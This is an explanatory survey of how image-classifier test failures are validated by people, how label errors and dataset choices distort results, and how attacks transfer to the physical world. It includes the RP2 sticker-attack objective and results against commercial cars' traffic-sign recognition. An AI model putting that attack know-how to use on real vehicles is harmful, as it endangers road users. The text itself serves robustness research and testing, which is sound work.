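When changes are drawn at random, a rule by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next input falls into a new cell. The estimate is the number of cells hit exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far. If 5,000 randomly altered digits fall into 300 cells and 25 of those contain a single digit, the chance is about 25/5,000, or 0.5%. The tester can also estimate the chance that the next input fails in a cell with no earlier failures, by counting the cells with exactly one failing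 digit instead. The rule does not work for DeepJanus or DeepHyperion, because their inputs depend on earlier ones. Their users can repeat the search with different random seeds and starting images, and continue if the new runs keep finding failures in new cells.

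## Checking that a reported failure is a real one

A test input generator counts an image as a failure when the network's answer differs from the label of the seed image. Suppose the seed is recorded as a 5 and the network classifies the altered version as a 6. The report of a failure can be false in three ways:

- The alteration has turned the digit into a smudge. The image is invalid, meaning that it shows nothing from the task's domain, and no answer would be correct.
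- The alteration has turned the 5 into a readable 6. The image is valid, but it has lost its original label and the network is right.
- The seed was a 6 all along, and the dataset's label was wrong.

### How many generated failures people confirm

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people to check the output of five test generation tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, and DeepJanus bends strokes. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal numbers from which a generative network builds an image. On MNIST and SVHN, each tool produced 100 misclassified images, all from the digit 5. On ImageNet, every tool except DeepJanus produced 20 misclassified images of pizza.

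Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 assessors online, and two of them judged each image. For the digits, assessors chose one of the ten classes or an option for images that showed no digit. Every survey contained one obvious image to catch inattentive assessors. Riccio and Tonella discarded an image if its two assessors disagreed about whether it was valid. The table shows what remained of each 100 reported failures. The last column is approximate because it comes from rounded percentages.

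| Dataset | Generator | Assessors agreed | Valid | Valid and label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93 | 75 | 69 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 96 | 96 | 56 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 94 | 93 | 50 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96 | 96 | 89 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 75 | 61 | 28 |
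| SVHN | DeepJanus | 76 | 46 | 4 |

On MNIST, all the Sinvad images that people agreed on were valid, but only 58% of them kept their label. On SVHN, valid images kept their label 38% of the time on average, but Sinvad's did so only 9% of the time. Its images looked like real house numbers, but most no longer showed a 5. Across all five tools, people confirmed about 72% of the reported failures on MNIST and 23% on SVHN.

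People read about 98% of SVHN's unaltered digits correctly, so blurred originals explain little of the loss on that dataset. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly because it lets the internal numbers leave the range seen in training, which Feature Perturbations does not. But Feature Perturbations kept the label of only 54% of its valid MNIST images, so staying within the range is not enough. Unlike Feature Perturbations, DeepJanus did better on MNIST than on SVHN. Its curves suit MNIST's white strokes on black, but they reduced SVHN's colour photographs to black-and-white outlines.

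On ImageNet, 83% to 100% of the valid images kept their label. The test used only 20 images per tool and a single class, so this is weak evidence about photographs in general.

### Generative models as generators

Image generators have improved since then. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds under the same search. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, generates images from a text prompt. The search changed the numbers from which each model builds its image until the classifier misclassified the result. It started from 100 seeds per model and skipped those that the classifier already misclassified.

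A total of 364 assessors checked the results, again two per image. These are the counts for the larger of two step sizes:

| Dataset | Generative model | Reported failures | Valid | Valid and label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | autoencoder | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | autoencoder | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
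| SVHN | diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | autoencoder | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |

On SVHN, the diffusion model produced the most reported failures but the fewest confirmed ones, so a tester who chose among the three generators by number of reported failures would have picked the worst. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model was the best, with 37 confirmed failures compared with five for the GAN.

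Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or label preservation, and recommend them because they find failures faster. Their counts for the diffusion model on SVHN are an exception. The smaller step produced 66 reported failures, of which people confirmed 15, while the larger step produced 95, of which people confirmed four. A tester should try both step sizes and have people check a sample from each before generating images in bulk.

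### Programs that judge validity

Checking by hand takes time, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a variational autoencoder on the same images as the network under test. The autoencoder rebuilds images badly if they are unlike its training images, so the validator rejects an image if the rebuilt copy differs too much from the original. DAIV sets its cut-off by comparing the training images with a different dataset, such as Fashion-MNIST for MNIST. SelfOracle uses only the training images and sets a cut-off that should reject 0.01% of them.

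The validators matched people's judgement 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But most of the images were valid, so a program that accepted every image would have scored about 88% on the same average. Of the 95 images that people agreed in rejecting, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29.

MNIST digits have a pure black background, and tools that alter pixels often lighten it slightly. DAIV therefore wrongly rejected 59 of the 99 readable digits from DLFuzz and 65 of the 75 from DeepXplore. It also wrongly accepted all 18 of the DeepXplore images that people could not read. DeepXplore had made some images almost entirely white or black, and a blank image is probably easy to rebuild.

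On SVHN, both validators rejected nearly all the images from DeepJanus because black-and-white outlines do not resemble photographs, although people could read 46 of the 76 images. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, including six that people rejected. The training photographs are so varied that the autoencoder learned to rebuild almost anything.

Neither validator checks the label, so an image labeled 5 that has become a perfect 6 passes. A tester can use a validator to decide which images people should look at first, but not to discard images that nobody has seen.

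A second classifier may not supply reliable labels, even if it is robust. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree, and had 60 people choose between the two classes in dispute. The four classifiers used to make the images matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

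That result is less damning than it looks. Two classifiers disagreed about each image, and every choice a person made matched exactly one of them, so the average agreement had to be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A second classifier is therefore a poor check on images that classifiers disagree about.

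### When the network should have changed its answer

These false reports all make a network look worse than it is, but a standard robustness test can also make it look better by missing a real failure. If an alteration changes what an image shows and the network keeps its old answer, the test counts this as a success.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits, within a set limit on the size of the change, so that people would read them as different digits. For each test digit, their program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide the alteration. One researcher also edited digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful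 if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

At the usual L∞ limit of 0.3, the program changed the label of 21% of the digits and the hand edits changed 26%. At 0.4, the program changed 37% and the hand edits changed 88%. None of the 100 unaltered digits changed label.

The networks mostly kept the old answer. On the images that people relabelled at a perturbation limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. At 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. Each percentage is based on a few dozen images at most, but the adversarially trained networks agreed with people less often than the ordinary one at both limits.

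One likely reason is that a network can become robust to perturbations of size 0.3 by ignoring everything darker than mid-grey, while people see the faint grey strokes and read a different digit. Ignoring these strokes does not lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, which contains hardly any faint digits.

Even a correct proof of robustness does not help, because it shows that the network keeps the original label, which is not always what a user would want. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proven robust accuracy of 87% at a perturbation size of 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

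These results weaken the case for 0.3 as a safe limit but don't overturn it. Changing a digit's meaning took a search, and even then about three-quarters of the digits kept their label. Still, measuring robust accuracy at 0.3 assumes that the original label stays correct after every change within the limit, which is false for about a quarter of the digits. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large limits still did worse than the ordinary network.

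An image can also become hard to recognize without looking like something else. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes large, visible changes that left a CIFAR-10 network's answer correct on every image but lowered a separate recognition program's accuracy to about 49%. A pilot with five people had similar results, and adversarial training did not reduce the effect.

### Attack images that fool people too

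The limits for colour photographs are much smaller, but false reports of failure still occur. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. Under attack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of these images and marked each answer as high or low confidence, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also labelled the altered versions.

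An altered image counted as valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 of the images, or 28% of the reported failures, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of the wrong class. The others showed no clear object. (This use of "invalid" covers both images that show nothing and images that have changed class.)

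The people were right on about 64% of the altered images. If they had also been right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to robust accuracy as model size and training data grow, and the curves level off near 90%. They conclude that perfect robustness at this limit is impossible because the attack produces images that no longer fit their labels.

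The attack explains only part of the gap between 90% and 100%. The three people scored 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so they also misread more than a tenth of the originals. If the 25% means percentage points, the attack accounts for about 6.6 of the missing 9.5 points, and originals that were already hard to read account for the rest.

Removing the 727 invalid images from the test set raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. This correction can only raise the score, because nobody labelled the images on which the network kept the original answer. If some of those images had changed class, as happened in the MNIST study, the network's true score would be lower.

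Later evidence has supported the main conclusion, although nobody appears to have repeated the study with a larger, independent group of labellers. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing an audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes. Most people classified an altered image of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain, as the network had done. The test was informal, and the authors chose the images.

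Other attacks leave the correct label unchanged. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns and averaged over 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, so the network failures on those images were mostly real. The share of false reports depends on the network as well as the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An ordinary network usually fails after a change too small to affect how a person labels the image, so a tester should expect more false reports as the network becomes more robust.

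### Wrong labels in the dataset

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports a study in which people checked labels that a program had flagged as suspicious in ten widely used test sets. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. Correcting them did not change how the networks ranked.

The average label error rate of 3.3% does not apply to every dataset. The rate on MNIST is probably well under 1%. If 3.3% of its test labels were wrong, a network that read every digit correctly would score 96.7%, but the best networks exceed 99.7%. The 40 people in the study by Tramèr and colleagues also gave the original label to all 100 unaltered MNIST digits.

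Even a low rate of label errors can distort a list of failures, because every mislabeled image that the network classifies correctly appears on the list. Suppose that a network misclassifies 100 of 10,000 images and that another 30 have the wrong label. If the network classifies those 30 correctly, the test reports 130 failures, and 23% of them are false.

Attacks usually start from images on which the network's answer matches the label, which excludes most mislabeled images. Those that remain can produce false failures. If an image of a 7 is labeled 1 and the network also answers 1, an attack that changes the answer to 7 has corrected the error, but the test counts it as a failure.

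### A checking procedure

People can check a few hundred images in an afternoon. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, a session of 203 judgements took about 20 minutes, or about six seconds each. At that speed, two people could each label 430 images in about 45 minutes.

1. **Draw the images at random.** Take a sample of the reported failures, or all of them if there are only a few hundred. Add the unaltered seed of each sampled failure, some altered images on which the network kept its answer, and a few obvious images as attention checks.
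2. **Hide the answers.** Shuffle the images, and show neither the seed's label nor the network's prediction. Show each altered image before its seed, so that the seed does not give the answer away. Offer every class and an option for "none of these". If there are too many classes to list, include several wrong ones besides the network's answer.
3. **Ask what the image shows.** Whether people notice an alteration is a different question. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a design for measuring that, and found that people easily spot images altered by attacks without a fixed distance limit. An image can look altered and still clearly show a 5.
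4. **Have two people label each image independently.** Neither should have built the network or the attack. Reznik and colleagues looked for answers given in under a second, failed attention checks, different answers to repeated images and long runs of the same answer. They settled the rule for excluding people in a pilot and then applied it unchanged, which removed four of 64.
5. **Settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.** A third person can label the disputed images, and any image without a majority stays in the report as unresolved.
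6. **Sort the failures.** A failure is confirmed if people give both the altered image and its seed the original label. The others are invalid, have changed class, had a wrong label from the start or remain unresolved.

The rule for handling disagreements can change the result a great deal. For Sinvad on SVHN, dropping the 26 disputed images gives a reassuring validity rate of 90%. When they are kept, people confirmed about six of the 100 reported failures, and the true number could be as high as 32 if every disputed image were a real failure.

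The report should give both the raw and the confirmed counts. Suppose an attack breaks 430 of 1,000 seeds, and people confirm 80 of 100 failures drawn at random. They would then confirm an estimated 344 of the 430 failures, with a 95% Wilson interval of 71% to 87%, or about 306 to 373 failures. If people reject the failure found for a seed, the tester should not record that seed as safe, because the attack stopped at the first image that fooled the network and a valid failure may exist nearby. Running the attack again with a smaller limit may find one.

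Label changes need a separate count for the altered images on which the network kept its answer. If people give a different label to five of 50 such images, about 10% of the apparent successes in that group are errors that the robust accuracy counts as correct.

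## What failures on small datasets say about the real world

A confirmed failure on MNIST or CIFAR-10 shows only that one network misclassifies one image. Testers usually want to draw broader conclusions, and the evidence for these varies. There is strong evidence that larger networks in real products have the same kind of weakness. The evidence is mixed on whether the method that did best on the small dataset will also do best on a large one. The measured failure rate is a poor predictor of how often a product will fail in use.

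### Adversarial examples in larger networks

Adversarial examples occur with larger images as well as small ones. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported them for AlexNet and QuocNet in the same paper as for MNIST. Attacks still succeed on networks for ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

The linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests that larger images are more vulnerable. In a linear model, the advantage of a deliberate change over a random one grows with the square root of the number of inputs, from a factor of 28 for an MNIST image to 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. Deep networks are only roughly linear, so these numbers don't predict how they will behave, but they give no reason to expect larger images to make a network safer.

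These attacks directly change the pixel values that go into the network. A product gets its images from a camera, and a faint pattern of pixel changes may not survive printing, distance and changing light.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked road signs themselves instead of digital images of them. Their method, RP2, looks for a pattern of stickers δ that minimises

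$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\| + \text{NPS}(\delta) + \text{average over } i \text{ of } J\left(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\right)$$

The mask $M$ confines the change to the sticker areas, and λ sets the weight on keeping the change small. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is low when the network $f$ gives the wrong class $y^*$ for many photographs $x_i$ of the sign, taken from different distances and angles. $T_i$ fits the stickers to each view. Eykholt and colleagues chose where to put the stickers by first running the search over the whole sign with a penalty that concentrates the change in a few places.

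Researchers tested two of their own road sign classifiers. One recognised 17 kinds of US sign with a clean accuracy of 91%. The other, trained on GTSRB with US stop signs in place of the German ones, had a clean accuracy of 95.7%. With black and white stickers on a stop sign, the US classifier classified it as "speed limit 45" from all 15 camera positions, and the GTSRB classifier classified it as "speed limit 80" from 12 of 15. When the researchers filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the attack produced the intended wrong answer in 84.8% of the sampled frames for the US classifier and 87.5% for the GTSRB one.

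The weakness also appeared in Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network. The network classified a microwave oven with a sticker on it as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs, and a coffee mug with a sticker on it as a cash machine in 10 of 14.

These results show that an attack can still work when the altered sign is photographed, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had white-box access to the networks and cropped the signs out of the pictures by hand. With less careful cropping, the US classifier gave the intended wrong answer in an average of 70% of cases and the GTSRB classifier in 60%, although 90% and 100% of their answers, respectively, were still wrong. The stickers are also plainly visible, so a robust accuracy measured at an L∞ limit of 8/255 does not apply to them.

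A car also needs an object detector to find the sign in a whole video frame. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) responded that the altered signs did not fool the detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of RP2 did. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs.

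### The same attacks on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested how well such attacks work on commercial cars. The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and drove them towards altered signs on a rooftop car park. They used RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE, all meant to stop the car from recognising a sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against two public detectors and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars.

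Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times.

| Attack | Success on other research models, from the original papers | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

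The overall success rate was 2 in 30, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks, but errors in their versions are unlikely to explain the gap, because those versions hid signs from the public detectors 60.5% to 98.7% of the time, close to or above the published rates.

Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, and each worked in all three of its runs. At least one popular product therefore has this weakness. Three runs per combination are too few to rule out occasional success in the other 28, since an attack that works a third of the time has a 30% chance of failing three times in a row. But those 28 failed in all 84 of their runs, so a typical success rate near 50% is implausible.

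Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. When Wang and colleagues showed one of these cars a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, the car still displayed the sign at the right place. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed every time the car could detect the sign. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works in 90% of them, it hides the sign only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the time.

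Memory helps attacks that make the car detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. An attack with a 10% chance of success at each of ten independent moments succeeds $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of the time. The failure rate per image can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the failure rate of the whole system. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

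Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that missed the stop sign had memory. Differences between the cars' networks and the public detectors probably matter too.

The 6.67% is not an estimate of the risk on the road either, because the cars moved at five miles per hour on sunny afternoons, and an attacker who extracted a car's own network might succeed much more often. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. However, they counted all the sales of five brands after testing only one model from each of four, so the true share could be lower.

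### Whether test generators keep their ranking

FTE had the best published success rate of the three attacks and was the only one that never worked on a car. The ranking of test input generators can also change between datasets. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, compared four of them on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

- DeepHunter changes brightness, rotation and similar properties, and keeps the altered images that raise neuron coverage or a related measure.
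- DeepFault looks for internal units that are active mainly when the network makes mistakes, then changes pixels to activate them.
- AdvGAN trains a second network to produce a harmful perturbation in one pass.
- Sinvad, which Riccio and Tonella also tested, works through a generative network.

For each dataset, the researchers used ten groups of 100 correctly classified test images as seeds. The table shows the share of seeds for which each tool found at least one misclassified version. The numbers in brackets are the average size of the change, by the study's own measure.

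| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% (2.50) | 72.0% (4.47) | 34.0% (12.26) |
| DeepFault | 1.0% (0.13) | 90.0% (7.85) | 42.6% (5.79) |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% (3.83) | 83.8% (5.34) | 32.0% (1.28) |
| Sinvad | 89.0% (9.41) | 52.3% (28.75) | 100% (infinite) |

Sinvad's 100% on ImageNet is not meaningful because the tool produced invalid images, some entirely black. The other three tools rank in opposite orders on ImageNet and MNIST. A tester who chose a tool by its MNIST results would have picked AdvGAN and rejected DeepFault, which did best on both sets of photographs.

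Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that DeepFault's strategy does not suit a dataset with such simple features. The size of the changes made to the images offers a simpler explanation. DeepFault's average change was 60 times as large on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, while AdvGAN's was a third as large on ImageNet as on MNIST. The researchers ran every tool with its default settings, so they did not hold the perturbation limit constant. They also used a different network for each dataset and had to modify three of the tools for ImageNet. The results show that the ranking of these tools, as supplied, does not carry over between datasets, but not that the datasets alone caused the reversal.

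DeepHunter's results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are similar by one measure and very different by another. It broke about 72% of the seeds on both datasets, but 38.2% of its altered MNIST images fooled the network, compared with 6.0% of its altered CIFAR-10 images. If each altered image had an independent chance of success at these rates, breaking 72% of the seeds would take two or three tries per seed on MNIST and about 21 on CIFAR-10.

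Running times changed even more. DeepFault took 0.18 seconds per image on MNIST and 743 seconds on ImageNet, about 4,000 times as long. AdvGAN's time rose from 15.6 seconds to 60. At these rates, 1,000 ImageNet images would take about 17 hours with AdvGAN, nearly nine days with DeepFault and 12.5 days with DeepHunter. A tester with a fixed amount of computing time might reasonably choose AdvGAN for ImageNet even though it breaks fewer seeds.

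CIFAR-10 was a better guide than MNIST to how natural the altered images would look on ImageNet. Mzoughi and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, a distance based on the internal features of a network. A lower value means the altered image looks more like the original. DeepHunter's images were closest to the originals on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at 0.23 and 0.22, and AdvGAN's came second on both. On MNIST, AdvGAN's images were the closest and DeepHunter's were the furthest.

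### Defences that depend on MNIST's simplicity

MNIST's high contrast makes some defences look better than they are, because thresholding (rounding every pixel to black or white) removes most of an L∞ change of 0.3. Lukas Schott and colleagues reported in 2018 that the best-known robust MNIST network, trained by Mądry and colleagues, performed little better than simple thresholding. The network was also highly vulnerable to perturbations measured by L2 distance or by the number of changed pixels. Thresholding does not work as a defence on CIFAR-10 because it would remove most of the detail in a photograph.

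Thresholding could not carry over to CIFAR-10, but adversarial training did. There, it also led the unmasked defences that Athalye and colleagues tested. However, its accuracy under attack was only about half what it reached on MNIST, even though the perturbation limit was far smaller. A defence can therefore outperform others on a second dataset and still be much less robust than it was on the first.

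In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples and found several that worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. One looked for brightened pixels near the edge of the image, which attacks often produced. Those pixels are black in almost every real digit, but photographs have no such border. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could leave the edges unchanged to avoid detection.

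### What a small dataset can refute

General claims are much easier to refute than to establish. If a developer claims that a defence makes image classifiers robust to small L∞ changes, one well-checked set of failures on MNIST is enough to disprove it. For example, once Carlini and Wagner had broken defensive distillation on MNIST, the general claim could be rejected without testing it on ImageNet.

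MNIST is well suited to this because robustness is unusually easy to achieve there, so a failure is strong evidence against a general defence.

A failure on MNIST does not refute a narrower claim, such as that a method works on photographs. DeepFault succeeded on only 1% of the MNIST seeds, but that would have been a bad reason to reject it for photographs. The tests on commercial cars showed that a failure in a digit classifier also does not prove that a particular car's network will fail.

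Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a defence may pass for reasons that apply only to MNIST. It makes sense to start with MNIST, reject any supposedly general defence that fails there, and repeat the test on CIFAR-10 and then on the product's own data. Each pass makes the next test worth running but does not replace it.

### New photographs for old test sets

A failure rate measured on a benchmark can predict failures in use only if it at least holds for new images of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built a new CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the collection the original images came from. They matched the original mix of subjects within each class, and two of them labelled the images using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000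 new photographs from Flickr, the image-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, even though nobody had altered the images. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models, the last of which is an older method that uses no deep network.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Errors per 1,000 images |
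|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 16 → 45 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 41 → 103 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 65 → 148 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 144 → 269 |

The best model lost the fewest percentage points on the new images, but it made nearly three times as many errors as a team would have expected from its original test score.

The ranking, by contrast, hardly changed. A straight line described the CIFAR-10 results well:

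$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.69 \times \text{original accuracy} - 72.7\%$$

The newest models lost the least accuracy, which is evidence against the explanation that years of work on the same test images had tuned the models to them. Such tuning should have made the newest models lose the most. Chance cannot explain the drop either, because the sampling error for 2,000 images is only about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder for networks. In a small test, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the old and new images.

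Robustness to small L∞ perturbations gave one CIFAR-10 network no advantage on new photographs. Recht and colleagues included this adversarially trained network in their tests, and its result fell almost exactly on the line for the other models.

### How the choice of images affects the measured drop

The ImageNet result later turned out to depend partly on how Recht and colleagues had selected the images. They had shown each candidate to at least ten people and recorded its selection frequency, the share who agreed that it showed the named class. They then chose new images whose frequencies matched those of the originals, and average accuracy on this set was 11.8 points below the original level. When they instead chose the images with the highest frequencies, average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original level, so choosing different photographs, all correctly labelled, moved the score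 by about 14 points.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. Ten votes measure an image's clarity only roughly. An image that 60% of all people would accept has about a 5% chance of getting at least nine votes out of ten. Images that score too high by chance are more common among unfiltered Flickr photographs than in ImageNet, whose makers had already removed most of the doubtful ones. The new images were therefore less clear than their scores suggested.

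A simple model shows how large the effect can be. If $n$ people judge each image, and two numbers α and β describe the spread of true selection frequencies among the Flickr photographs, the new test set behaves like a mixture. A share of

$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

resembles ImageNet, and the rest resembles the unfiltered photographs. With $n = 10$ and the example values α = β = 2, the unfiltered share is 4/14, or 29%.

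Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 people. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the difference, only about 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 percentage points remained unexplained. In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, Anzaku et al. (2024) mention another possible cause, that the two sets may differ in how many images show several kinds of object.

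The correction does not explain the drop on CIFAR-10, where Recht and colleagues did not match images in this way. It also does not make the original score a good forecast of a product's performance. A camera records whatever is in front of it, including many scenes most people would find unclear, so a team has no reason to expect inputs as easy as those in a carefully filtered test set.

### Synthetic changes and natural ones

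Testers often use corruptions such as artificial fog because real photographs of every condition are expensive to collect. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) studied whether success on such synthetic changes predicts success on natural distribution shifts. The paper defines these as differences between collections of unmodified images, such as the original ImageNet test set and the new one. The study tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions.

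More accurate models usually do better everywhere, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from clean accuracy. They fitted a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted images from its clean accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model $f$ exceeds this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{accuracy on shifted images} - \beta(\text{clean accuracy})$$

The CIFAR-10 line from Recht and colleagues, for example, predicts that a model with 95% clean accuracy will score 87.9% on the new images. If the model scored 90% instead, its effective robustness would be 2.1 points.

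Robustness to synthetic changes predicted very little about robustness to natural ones. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Few training methods helped on any natural shift. Much larger training sets helped most, but even the best of these models only reduced the accuracy drop on the new ImageNet images from 8.6 points to 7.5.

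The low correlations may make synthetic tests look less useful than they are. For ordinary models, clean accuracy alone predicted accuracy on the new ImageNet images almost perfectly, and even the best of the highly accurate models scored only about two points above that prediction. This left little effective robustness to predict, and correlations with a quantity that hardly varies tend to be weak.

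Video was a partial exception. Taori and colleagues took groups of neighbouring frames that look alike to people and scored each model on its worst frame. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points higher than expected from their clean accuracy. Some benefit makes sense, because the slight changes between frames resemble small perturbations. But adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models scored 8.5 and 0.7 points below ordinary ones on the worst frames.

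Later work on street scenes is more favourable to synthetic tests. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. They found a strong correlation between average performance under artificial corruptions and performance on photographs taken in bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same result and concludes that testers do not need to photograph such conditions.

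The two sets of findings are compatible. Artificial fog imitates real fog, but no standard corruption imitates the difference between two collections of ordinary photographs. The 2025 studies also report correlations in performance itself, which may arise simply because better networks do better on both tests. Taori and colleagues removed that effect before calculating their correlations.

A strong correlation is also not enough to predict a failure rate. Suppose three networks score 90%, 80% and 70% under artificial fog and 60%, 50% and 40% in real fog. The correlation is perfect, but every network is 30 points less accurate in real fog. A tester can use the artificial fog to choose among the networks, but still needs some real photographs to estimate how often the chosen one will fail. The best choice can also depend on how strongly the images are altered. *CNS-Bench* (2025) compared networks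 at seven levels of contrast and found that their ranking can differ between levels, which an average over all levels would not show.

The 2020 results mostly describe networks trained on ImageNet, and the tests measure how well they handle images that differ from ImageNet. According to *LAION-C* (2025), these older tests are now easier for models trained on large collections of web images. Such a model has probably seen many images of snow, drawings and blurred photographs during training. Its higher score reflects a real improvement under those conditions, but is weaker evidence of how it will handle a condition missing from its training data.

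### How real attackers behave

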